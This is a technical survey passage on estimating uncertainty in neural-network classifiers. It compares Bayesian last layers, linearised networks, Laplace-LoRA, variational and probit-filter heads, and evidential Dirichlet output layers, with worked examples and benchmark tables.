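Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that last-layer methods underestimate uncertainty because they use a single fixed backbone, when many others could also have fit the training data. Linearising the whole network accounts for the earlier layers by approximating the output as a linear function of small changes in all the weights. The variance then includes the effect of every weight, but the computation is enormous.

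Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction. They use the training data to predict, from the feature vector, how sensitive the output is to the earlier weights. If $A$ is the matrix of this prediction and $s^2$ the noise variance in a regression problem, the corrected variance is

$$v = h^\top\Big(\tfrac{1}{s^2}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top + (I + A^\top A)^{-1}\Big)^{-1} h$$

An ordinary last layer with prior variance 1 has $I$ in place of $(I + A^\top A)^{-1}$. The correction therefore widens the prior, and they prove that it never reduces the variance. Suppose $A^\top A$ is 3 in some direction. If the training data contribute 4 to the curvature there, the variance rises only from 0.20 to 0.24. If the data contribute nothing, it rises from 1 to 4.

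They report better calibration than standard Bayesian last layers on several tasks. However, they prove only that the corrected variance is larger than the original, which is an improvement only if the original was too small. The correction also does not help against feature collapse.

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared a linearised last layer with a linearised full network in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* and reached the opposite conclusion. To draw one sample, they added random noise to the trained weights, then used gradient descent to bring the linearised model's outputs on the training data back to their original values. This removes the noise in directions that affect the training outputs and leaves it in the others. The spread of the samples' outputs on a new input measures the uncertainty.

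Neither version was consistently better, either on nine regression datasets or for image networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Ensembles of separately trained networks gave the strongest results overall, but Wilson and colleagues lacked the resources to run them on ImageNet.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The score in the table is the AUROC, averaged over five runs, for separating correct from incorrect predictions by their variance.

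| Linearised part | Score | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71.2 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21.0 GB |

The last layer needed about a tenth of the time and under a third of the memory. The difference in score is small compared with the variation between runs, but five runs are too few to rule out a real disadvantage of around 0.04. The score measures only ranking, not calibration.

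The theoretical part compares the marginal likelihoods of the two models as network width and the number of training examples grow in proportion. In this analysis, the full network has an advantage only when training examples far outnumber last-layer features. This is common. For example, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 such features, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. In small experiments, however, the advantage disappeared once the network was trained.

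The theorem assumes random Gaussian weights, as in a network before training, and inputs that are almost at right angles to one another. It also assumes that the labels are noise unrelated to the inputs, and it requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions prevent a direct link to trained networks on realistic data. The case for the last layer therefore rests mainly on their experiments.

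Wilson and colleagues take those experiments to suggest that uncertainty lies in how a network uses its features and not in the features themselves. The success of ensembles is evidence against this, since each member learns its own backbone. Linearising a full network considers only small changes around one backbone, so it too may miss most of the variation between backbones. A tie between the two linearised models therefore does not show that the features are certain.

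Wieczorek and colleagues provide some evidence that earlier layers can matter. They started from networks whose weights all had a Gaussian distribution and passed means and variances through every layer in a single pass. An older method linearises each layer, which leaves the mean logits unchanged. It improved calibration but was no better than the plain network for choosing which predictions to withhold. In the new method, the variances also affect the means. With a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, it could classify 56.9% of test images at a 1% error rate, compared with 51.9% for temperature scaling. On ImageNet, however, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE (1.34% against 1.40%).

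### Fine-tuned language models

A last-layer Gaussian suits a language model that chooses between a few labels, as in the film-review experiment, but it is much harder to use for next-word prediction. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 features and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even the KFAC matrix for the classes would have 2.5 billion entries.

Much of the recent work on language models therefore places the uncertainty in the adapters of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by freezing each large weight matrix $W_0$ and learning a small correction, $W = W_0 + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., 2024) fits a Gaussian over the adapter weights after training. The steps are the same as for a last layer, except that one has to linearise the network to obtain the Gaussian over its logits. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*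 (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, includes Laplace-LoRA.

Because the adapters sit inside the network, this approach also covers some of the uncertainty in the features. However, each prediction requires a backward pass through the model, according to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), and the curvature matrices take up a lot of memory. A last layer doesn't need the backward pass because its logits are already linear in its weights.

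The prior variance is as important here as in a last layer. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) estimates it before fine-tuning begins, using the pretrained model's error on each training example and the gradient of its output with respect to the weights. If one change to the weights could explain all the labels, examples with similar gradients should have errors in the same direction. The strength of this pattern indicates how large a change to expect. With $\alpha$ fixed, the best prior precision (one over the variance) is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so going from rank 4 to rank 16 halves it. On the language model RoBERTa-large, the estimated prior gave better NLL and calibration than either the plain MAP weights or a prior chosen by marginal likelihood.

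Some newer methods change the order of the steps. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes the curvature at a fixed checkpoint without fine-tuning any adapters, while *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning.

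## Training a last layer as a distribution over weights

The Laplace approximation derives the spread of the weights from the curvature of the loss after training. Variational inference instead gives the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution from the start of training and adjusts its mean and covariance to fit the data, so the backbone can be trained jointly with that distribution.

### A lower bound on the likelihood

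Let $W$ stand for the last layer's weights, $p(W)$ for their prior and $q(W)$ for the Gaussian that training adjusts. The natural objective would be the marginal likelihood, but for a softmax it has no exact formula. Variational inference instead maximises a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm:

$$\log P(\text{labels}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(\text{labels} \mid W)\big] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

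The first term is high if weights drawn from $q$ usually give the labels high probability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. The gap between the two sides equals the divergence of $q$ from the true posterior, so raising the bound brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

In the earlier example with a single weight, the data added 4 to the curvature and the prior variance was 1. If the loss is quadratic, a variance of $s^2$ lowers the first term of the bound by $2s^2$ and adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(s^2 - \log s^2)$ to the divergence. The bound is highest at $s^2 = 1/(4+1) = 0.2$, which is also the Laplace answer. The two methods give different answers when the loss is not quadratic or when the backbone is still changing.

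Applying this to a whole network doubles the number of learnable parameters, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, because every weight needs a variance as well as a mean. Restricting $q$ to the last layer avoids most of that increase.

### Removing the sampling from the softmax

For one training example, the first term is the average logit of the true class minus the average of $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The second average has no closed form. Blundell and colleagues estimated such terms by sampling weights at every training step, which makes the gradients noisy.

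Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replaced the average with an upper limit. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of $e^z$ for a Gaussian $z$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$ is exactly $e^{m+v/2}$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(y \mid h, W)\big] \;\ge\; m_y - \log\sum_k e^{\,m_k + v_k/2}, \qquad v_k = h^\top S_k h + \sigma_k^2$$

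Here $m_k$ is the mean logit of class $k$, $S_k$ is the covariance of that class's weights, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of extra noise in the logit. When all the variances are zero, the right-hand side is minus the ordinary cross-entropy. For the image at the kerb, with logits of 4, 1 and 2, the cross-entropy was 0.17 if the label was pedestrian. If each logit has a variance of 1, the new loss is 0.67.

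The bound overcharges for uncertainty when the prediction is secure. However far the true class leads, the loss cannot fall below $v_y/2$, although the exact average would fall almost to zero. Setting the derivative of the whole objective with respect to $S_k$ to zero shows the effect on the learned covariance:

$$S_k^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I + \sum_i \tilde p_{ik}\, h_i h_i^\top$$

where $\tilde p_{ik}$ is the softmax of $m_k + v_k/2$ for example $i$. In the Laplace approximation the corresponding factor is $p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})$. Take 50,000 training examples in ten equal classes, each with a probability of 0.9999 for its true class. The Laplace factors for one class add up to about 1, and those of the variational bound to about 5,000. The variational head will therefore be much more certain of its weights than a Laplace approximation with the same prior.

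Training a variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL) takes the same loop as an ordinary network:

1. Run a mini-batch through the backbone to get the feature vectors.
2. Compute each class's $m_k$ and $v_k$, and from them the loss above.
3. Add the Kullback–Leibler term divided by the number of training examples, and the usual weight decay for the backbone.
4. Take one gradient step on the backbone's weights and on the means and covariances of the head.

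Users can also freeze a trained backbone and train only the head. Training requires no sampling, but at test time the head averages the softmax over sampled logits, as last-layer Laplace can. Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless list the method among the closed-form methods.

On CIFAR-10, each mini-batch took 5.2% longer than with an ordinary head. Memory becomes a problem with many classes, because with 512 features, full covariance matrices need 1.3 million numbers for ten classes and 131 million for a thousand. Keeping only the diagonals reduces the thousand-class figure to 512,000.

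Harrison and colleagues also proposed a generative version, a density head that models each class as a Gaussian with an uncertain mean. Its class probabilities have a closed form.

### Results from 2024

Harrison and colleagues tested the heads on a 28-layer wide ResNet. The AUROC column shows how well the confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

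| Head | ECE, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.8% | 0.183 | 10.7% | 0.941 | 94.6% |
| VBLL, trained with the backbone | 2.2% | 0.160 | 4.0% | 0.913 | 96.9% |
| VBLL on a finished backbone | 2.4% | 0.176 | 6.3% | 0.831 | 94.3% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.0% | 0.133 | 21.0% | 1.048 | 96.5% |
| SNGP | 1.7% | 0.149 | 3.0% | 0.761 | 96.0% |
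| Ensemble | 1.1% | 0.124 | 4.1% | 0.674 | 94.7% |

When trained together with the backbone, VBLL beat the plain softmax on every measure and kept or slightly raised accuracy. But SNGP had a lower ECE and NLL than VBLL on both datasets. Last-layer Laplace was the best-calibrated head on CIFAR-10 and by far the worst on CIFAR-100, where its ECE was 21%. Because averaging over weights lowers confidence, this error probably reflects underconfidence from a prior variance that was too large.

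The comparison doesn't include a temperature-scaled softmax. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, a softmax network with about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 4.6% after temperature scaling. The training differed, but fitting a single temperature might well have achieved most of VBLL's improvement in ECE from 10.7% to 4.0%.

The generative version did worse. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 76.7%, below the softmax's 79.9%, and fitting it to a finished backbone gave an NLL of 3.03. Harrison and colleagues improved its detection by refitting the covariances after training, but the refitted head was dramatically overconfident when used to predict labels. Mukhoti and colleagues kept the softmax because of the same conflict between good densities and good class probabilities.

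VBLL seemed most useful with few labels. Harrison and colleagues trained heads on features from OPT-175B, a large language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using training sets of 10 to 25,000 reviews. With the smaller sets, both versions of VBLL had a clearly lower NLL and ECE than an ordinary neural-network head.

VBLL classifiers have two weaknesses on inputs far from the training data. Harrison and colleagues found that two common optimisers, momentum SGD and AdamW, produced different uncertainty there, so part of the head's uncertainty estimate comes from the choice of optimiser. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) adds that a VBLL classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the learned features, and concludes that the method cannot properly forecast uncertainty where data are sparse.

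### One yes-or-no question per class

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Gaussian over the last layer but trains the head without gradient descent. Its probit filter represents each label as a set of binary labels, one per class. Class $k$ has a score $a_k = w_k^\top h$, and its binary label is 1 with probability $\Phi(a_k)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

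Suppose the scores are 1 for pedestrian, −1 for car and −0.5 for cyclist. The probabilities of a yes are 0.84, 0.16 and 0.31. They do not add up to one, because independent questions can produce several yeses or none. Requiring exactly one yes gives proper class probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\rho(a_k)}{\sum_j \rho(a_j)}, \qquad \rho(a) = \frac{\Phi(a)}{\Phi(-a)}$$

In the example, the class probabilities are 0.89, 0.03 and 0.08. They still come from a softmax, applied to $\log\rho(a_k)$ instead of $a_k$. Marković and colleagues approximate $\log \rho(a)$ by about $1.6a + 0.07a^3$ when they compute the loss and the predictions.

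The filter learns the weights using the simpler model, in which the answers are independent. That model gives the correct pattern (yes, no, no) a probability of $0.84 \times 0.84 \times 0.69 = 0.49$. The pattern's probability is always less than the class probability, here 0.89, so a lower bound for the simpler model is also a lower bound for the proper one.

The simple model has a convenient equivalent form. Each answer is yes when a hidden score, equal to $a_k$ plus standard Gaussian noise, exceeds zero. Anyone who knew the hidden scores could find the weights by linear regression, which has an exact Gaussian solution. For each mini-batch, the filter therefore alternates between two steps:

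1. Estimate the hidden scores from the current mean weights and the labels.
2. Compute new mean weights by regression on these estimates.

If the current pedestrian score is 1, the estimate rises to 1.29 when the image shows a pedestrian and falls to −0.53 when it does not, so a surprising label moves the weights further. Repeating the two steps leads to a single solution, and the researchers repeated them 32 to 256 times per mini-batch.

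The regression also gives the covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights:

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \Sigma_{\text{old}}^{-1} + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

This formula does not use the labels or the predictions, so all classes share one covariance matrix. For the same reason, an example the network classifies with near certainty counts as much as a doubtful one, unlike in the Laplace approximation. With 1,280 features and a constant, the matrix has about 820,000 distinct entries, regardless of the number of classes. A diagonal VBLL needs 1.28 million entries for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet but 250,000 for 196 classes.

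### Keeping the uncertainty from vanishing

Every mini-batch adds to $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the variance of the weights would shrink towards zero and the head would end up with a single setting of the weights. To prevent this, the filter adds a small amount $q$, the process noise, to the variance of each weight before every update. In one direction of feature space, where each mini-batch contributes a precision of $\lambda$, the variance then follows

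$$\Sigma_m = \Big[(\Sigma_{m-1} + q)^{-1} + \lambda\Big]^{-1} \;\longrightarrow\; \approx \sqrt{q/\lambda}$$

for small $q$. If $\lambda$ is 4 and the variance starts at 1, it falls to 0.000025 after 10,000 mini-batches without process noise. With $q = 0.0001$ it levels off near 0.005, which is 200 times larger. The head pays for this by forgetting. In this example, each mini-batch influences the mean weights for only about 50 steps.

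Marković and colleagues give two reasons for the process noise. During fine-tuning, the backbone changes, so the best last layer changes too and older evidence becomes less relevant. With a frozen backbone, the best last layer stays the same, but they argue that without the noise, confidence would grow with the amount of data seen, regardless of the evidence about a particular input.

The second argument is weaker as Bayesian reasoning, since a posterior over fixed weights should narrow as data accumulate. But the filter passes over the same training images many times, with a median of 13 passes on one dataset and 686 on another, and counts them as new evidence each time. How much the process noise corrects for this overcounting depends on $q$. Because the researchers choose $q$ by the NLL on held-out data, it resembles a fitted temperature more than a belief about the world.

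The best value of $q$ also depends on the length of training. Marković and colleagues derived that $q$ should be inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long needs a quarter of the noise. In a test with one backbone, the best of seven values fell from 0.000129 at 781 steps to 0.0000129 at 2,502 and 0.00000129 at 5,004, roughly as predicted. With a value about 100 times too large, the NLL stopped improving halfway through training and then got worse.

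### A temperature for each input

At test time, the probit function gives an exact average over the weights. If $\mu_k$ is the mean weight vector of class $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(w_k^\top h)\big] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k^\top h}{s(h)}\right), \qquad s(h) = \sqrt{1 + q\lVert h\rVert^2 + h^\top \Sigma h}$$

The filter divides every class's score by the same number $s(h)$ and then converts the scores into class probabilities. $s$ is larger for feature vectors that point in directions that were rare in the training data. If $s$ were the same for all inputs, this would be temperature scaling, applied to the scores before the cubic formula. With $s = 2$, the scores 1, −1 and −0.5 become 0.5, −0.5 and −0.25, and the confidence drops from 0.89 to 0.67.

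As with temperature scaling, the division preserves the order of the scores, and $\rho$ increases with the score, so the uncertainty of the weights never changes the predicted class. Any difference in accuracy between the probit filter and another head must therefore come from the mean weights.

Wieczorek and colleagues explain that uniform rescaling improves calibration but does not help in choosing which predictions to withhold, because it leaves the inputs in the same order of uncertainty. Using a separate divisor for each input can change which predictions look most reliable.

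### Tests on frozen features

Marković and colleagues trained heads on frozen features from DINOv3, a family of image backbones pretrained without labels. They compared the probit filter with a temperature-scaled softmax head and a diagonal VBLL. They trained each head for 30,000 steps and tuned its settings separately. The table shows averages over ten runs with the largest backbone. The false-positive rates are FPR@95, with confidence as the score.

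| Test | Measure | Scaled softmax | VBLL | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars (196 classes) | Accuracy | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Stanford Cars | NLL | 0.372 | 0.388 | 0.257 |
| Oxford Pets (37 classes) | NLL | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.171 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | FPR@95 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | FPR@95 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | FPR@95 | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

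With this backbone, the filter had the best accuracy and NLL on all five classification tasks, which also included food, flowers and textures. VBLL did not have a lower NLL than the scaled softmax on any task, and its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the softmax's on each. The 2024 experiments did not include this comparison. It suggests that a variational head trained by gradient descent adds little to a well-tuned softmax with a fitted temperature.

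This evidence is not enough to dismiss VBLL altogether. The researchers did not test it with full covariances, and they tuned six settings for it with about as many search trials as they used for the filter's three. It also accepted fewer unfamiliar images than the softmax in all three detection tests. Similarly, in *probly*'s ImageNet benchmark, a single softmax network was highly competitive at choosing which predictions to withhold, but ensembles clearly beat it at recognising unfamiliar photographs.

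The probit filter's gains in NLL may not reflect better calibration. On Stanford Cars, its accuracy was 4.5 points higher, which by itself would lower the NLL. Marković and colleagues leave out ECE because it depends on the choice of bins, so their results don't separate the effect of accuracy from that of calibration. On CIFAR-100, the filter was slightly more accurate than the other heads and the best at detecting unfamiliar images, which were of house numbers. But its probabilities for familiar images were worse, with the highest NLL at 0.203, compared with 0.188 for the scaled softmax and 0.193 for VBLL.

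The results were also mixed with smaller backbones. With the smallest, the filter had a higher NLL than the scaled softmax on three of the five tasks:

| Task, smallest backbone | Scaled softmax, NLL | Probit filter, NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 0.437 | 0.464 |
| Food-101 | 0.387 | 0.408 |
| Textures | 0.595 | 0.622 |

It trailed on three tasks with the second-smallest backbone and on two with the third-smallest. The researchers tuned all three heads only on the largest backbone and reused those settings for the others, so the trend may be partly due to poor settings. Tuning can matter a great deal for the filter. On Oxford Pets, about one in nine search trials with the chosen batch size and number of repetitions failed, although all ten final runs succeeded.

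The low false-positive rates are the best evidence that $s(h)$ responds to unfamiliar inputs, but they are indirect. A direct test would keep the filter's mean weights and replace $s(h)$ with a constant. When a different search criterion selected the smallest allowed process noise, $q = 10^{-6}$, the false-positive rate for house numbers against CIFAR-10 tripled. This unplanned comparison is close to a direct test, but changing $q$ also changes the mean weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of $s(h)$.

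### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

In fine-tuning, the backbone changes while the head learns. At each step, the loss under the current head gives the gradient for the backbone, and the filter then updates the head using the same mini-batch's features and labels. Marković and colleagues trained the largest DINOv3 backbone on ImageNet for two epochs, with five runs per head. The lower half of the table shows results averaged over four altered versions of ImageNet, for which the softmax temperature was still fitted on ordinary images.

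| Test images | Measure | Scaled softmax | VBLL | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet | NLL | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet | Brier score | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.163 |
| Four altered sets | Accuracy | 83.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| Four altered sets | NLL | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
| Four altered sets | Brier score | 0.248 | 0.242 | 0.235 |
| Four altered sets | AUROC | 66.2% | 65.6% | 67.7% |

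The differences on ordinary images are small but larger than the variation between runs. They also give better evidence about the quality of the probabilities than the frozen-feature results do. After one epoch, the filter had an NLL of 0.376. Every softmax run at some point exceeded the filter's accuracy at that stage, but none reached an NLL below 0.387.

On the altered images, VBLL had a lower NLL than the scaled softmax, although its NLL was higher on ordinary images. The filter had better average accuracy and NLL than VBLL, but the differences were within about one standard deviation. Despite its better average, the filter had the highest NLL on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, at 1.33, compared with 1.29 for the softmax and 1.25 for VBLL.

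An input-dependent temperature also did not stop confidence from becoming less informative as fine-tuning went on. On ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions, the AUROC for telling altered images from ordinary ones fell from its peak by 0.073 for the filter, 0.059 for the softmax and 0.028 for VBLL, while accuracy and NLL held steady or improved. The final AUROC was 0.673 for the softmax and 0.663 for the filter.

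The filter's clearest practical advantage was speed. On average, it matched the softmax's final accuracy, NLL and Brier score after 8.7 hours, whereas the softmax runs lasted 17.4 hours. No VBLL run reached those scores in 18.1 hours. The twofold speedup may be somewhat overstated, because it compares the time the filter took to first reach those scores with the full length of the softmax runs, some of which may have come close earlier. All heads also trained with a constant learning rate and without data augmentation. Many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, which might have helped the softmax and VBLL more than the filter, since their heads depend on it directly.

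### A variational last layer for brain scans

In *BMDS-Net*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a variational last layer to mark tumours in three-dimensional brain scans. For each voxel (a small volume element), the network gives a separate probability for each of three overlapping tumour regions. After training the whole network normally, they froze everything except the last layer, gave its weights a Gaussian distribution and trained that distribution for 30 more epochs. They drew one random set of weights per step instead of using a sampling-free bound. Their loss also rewards overlap with the true tumour outline, so the objective is not strictly a lower bound on a likelihood.

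| System | Training cost | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network (Swin UNETR) | 1× | 0.0152 | 0.0421 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 3× | 0.0035 | 0.0210 |
| BMDS-Net with variational last layer | about 1.2× | 0.0037 | 0.0218 |

Calibration close to an ensemble's, with 40% of the training compute, would be valuable in a hospital. But BMDS-Net differs from the standard network in its architecture and training loss as well as its last layer, and Zhou and colleagues rightly attribute the improvement to the whole system. The comparison does not include BMDS-Net with an ordinary last layer or a temperature-scaled version of either network. The errors are also averaged over all voxels, most of which are probably far from any tumour and easy to classify, so they are weak evidence of calibration at the tumour's edge, where a surgeon most needs reliable probabilities.

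Prediction took about 4.1 seconds per block of a scan, compared with 0.2 seconds without the uncertainty estimate, because the researchers ran the network 20 times. Only the last layer is random, so running the backbone once and the last layer 20 times on the same features would avoid most of the extra time.

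## Output layers that predict a distribution over class probabilities

A Bayesian last layer obtains a distribution over class probabilities by using many settings of its weights. A Dirichlet head uses a single setting and, in one pass through the network, outputs a Dirichlet distribution over lists of class probabilities such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

### Evidence in place of logits

A Dirichlet distribution over $K$ classes has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. With $S$ for the sum of the parameters, its density, mean and variance are

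$$D(p \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \text{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}{S+1}$$

If every parameter is 1, all lists of probabilities are equally likely. Multiplying all the parameters by ten keeps the mean and narrows the spread.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a function whose output is never negative, such as a ReLU. They call the output for class $k$ the evidence $e_k$, and set $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. The probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$, where $S$ is the sum of $\alpha_k$ over all $K$ classes. They also compute a separate uncertainty score, $u = K/S$.

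| Evidence | Class probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| (9, 0, 0) | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.25 |
| (99, 99, 99) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 |

A softmax can assign a probability of one third to each of three classes, but this output does not distinguish between a lack of evidence and plenty of conflicting evidence.

The evidence works like a count of observations. A Bayesian estimate that starts from a uniform prior would also give 0.83 after nine observations of one class and none of the others. The ML layer uses the same formula, but with histogram heights instead of learned evidence and a small constant instead of 1.

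That added 1 matters more as the number of classes grows. If all the evidence goes to one class, a confidence of 0.9 requires evidence of 17 with three classes, 80 with ten and 8,990 with a thousand. Later versions therefore make the total added to the evidence adjustable. With a total of 2 shared among a thousand classes, evidence of 18 is enough for the same confidence.

### The loss and its penalty

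Sensoy and colleagues train the network on the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, the average has an exact formula:

$$L = \sum_k (y_k - \bar p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)}{S+1}$$

To this they add a penalty on misleading evidence. They set the true class's parameter back to 1, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting Dirichlet from the flat one:

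$$\lambda_t\,\text{KL}\big(D(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,D(1,\dots,1)\big), \qquad \lambda_t = \min(1,\, t/10)$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ increases with the training epoch $t$, because applying the full penalty from the start could lead the network to assign no evidence to any class.

Suppose a network outputs evidence of (9, 0, 0) for pedestrian, car and cyclist. If the image shows a pedestrian, the loss is 0.064 and the penalty is zero. If it shows a car, the loss is 1.56 and the full penalty adds 2.29. With no evidence for any class, the total would be only 0.83, so a network that cannot classify an image minimizes its expected loss by outputting no evidence.

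The training set contains no unfamiliar inputs, so this loss does not directly control the evidence the network assigns to them. Hein and colleagues showed that, far from the training data, the logits of a ReLU network change linearly with distance. If any logit rises, its evidence grows without limit and $u$ falls to zero, so $u$ reaches 1 only if all the logits fall.

### Prior networks and the Dirichlet layer of Gast and Roth

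Malinin and Gales (2018) introduced prior networks in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. These networks are trained on both kinds of input to output a sharp Dirichlet distribution for familiar inputs and a flat one for unfamiliar inputs. With three classes and a sharpness of 100, the target Dirichlet parameters are (101, 1, 1) for a pedestrian and (1, 1, 1) for an unfamiliar image.

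The way training measures the distance to these targets matters when labels are ambiguous. Suppose half the copies of an image are labeled "car" and half "cyclist". In the original version, the best Dirichlet has to cover a peak at each of these two classes, so it spreads out, and accuracy can suffer. A later version reverses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes the best Dirichlet (1, 51, 51), with a sharp peak at even odds between the two classes.

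Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, kept the softmax for the mean of the Dirichlet. Their network outputs a logit and a variance $v_k$ for each class, and then computes

$$m = \text{softmax}(z), \qquad s = c_1 + c_2\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k m_k v_k}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{m_k}{s}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. With the probabilities 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114 and $s = 0.1$, the parameters are 8.44, 0.42 and 1.14. Changing $s$ to 0.01 makes them ten times larger but leaves the class probabilities alone. Training maximises the Dirichlet density at the true label, slightly smoothed because the density only covers probabilities above zero.

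They considered the more natural choice of treating the label as one draw from the Dirichlet's probabilities, but rejected it because it leads back to softmax and cross-entropy. The probability of one label, averaged over a Dirichlet, is just the mean, $\alpha_y/S$, so a single label carries no information about the spread.

### Accuracy and unfamiliar inputs

In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues found that networks with a Dirichlet output layer had competitive accuracy. On handwritten digits, their small network reached 99.3%, against 99.4% for a softmax network. On five of the CIFAR-10 classes, the Dirichlet network reached 83%, against 76% for softmax and 84% for Monte Carlo dropout. When they rotated an image of the digit 1, the softmax network classified it with high confidence as a 2 and then as a 5, while the Dirichlet network assigned lower probabilities beyond about 50 degrees.

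They used letters and the other five CIFAR-10 classes as unfamiliar inputs. On these, their method gave class probabilities much closer to uniform than the competing methods did, but they reported no AUROC.

On CIFAR-10, Gast and Roth's layer raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.9% but barely changed the NLL, from 0.369 to 0.366. They illustrate its better calibration with a plot from a network that also passes uncertainty through all its earlier layers. Uncertainty follows the actual error closely in that plot, but the network's NLL was 0.450, clearly worse than the softmax's 0.369.

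*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects CIFAR-10 results for several members of the family. The posterior network in the table derives its evidence from a density over features, R-EDL tunes the total added to the evidence, and GEDL is the paper's own method. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve for separating CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, first using confidence and then using the Dirichlet's total $S$ or a score derived from it.

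| Method | Accuracy | House numbers, by confidence | House numbers, by total | CIFAR-100, by confidence | CIFAR-100, by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, reversed | 64.8% | 53.6% | 49.4% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Posterior network | 84.9% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| Evidential layer | 83.6% | 78.9% | 79.1% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| R-EDL | 90.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| GEDL | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.6% | 88.3% | 85.4% |

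The special uncertainty score was hardly better than plain confidence for any method except GEDL, and there it helped on house numbers and hurt on CIFAR-100. For the original evidential layer, a little algebra explains the tie. If all the evidence goes to one class, then

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,u$$

so the two scores rank every input identically. The penalty on misleading evidence pushes the network towards exactly this case.

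The table doesn't include an ordinary softmax network or any calibration results. Its accuracies are low compared with the 96% that Mukhoti and colleagues' softmax network reached on the same data. Liu and colleagues took the older methods' results from the original papers or from released networks, which may have been trained differently.

Results were less favourable in a larger comparison, the ImageNet benchmark of *probly*, in which all methods started from a ResNet-50. The evidential layer and the posterior network were worse than a single softmax network at choosing which predictions to withhold, and both were among the worst methods at recognising photographs of textures and of unfamiliar plants and animals.

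### What one label per input cannot teach

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that a network cannot learn from training data how uncertain it should be. Labels are draws from the true class probabilities, so a network can learn those probabilities from labels. To learn a distribution over probabilities, it would need draws from that distribution. No such draws exist, because each input has only one true list of class probabilities.

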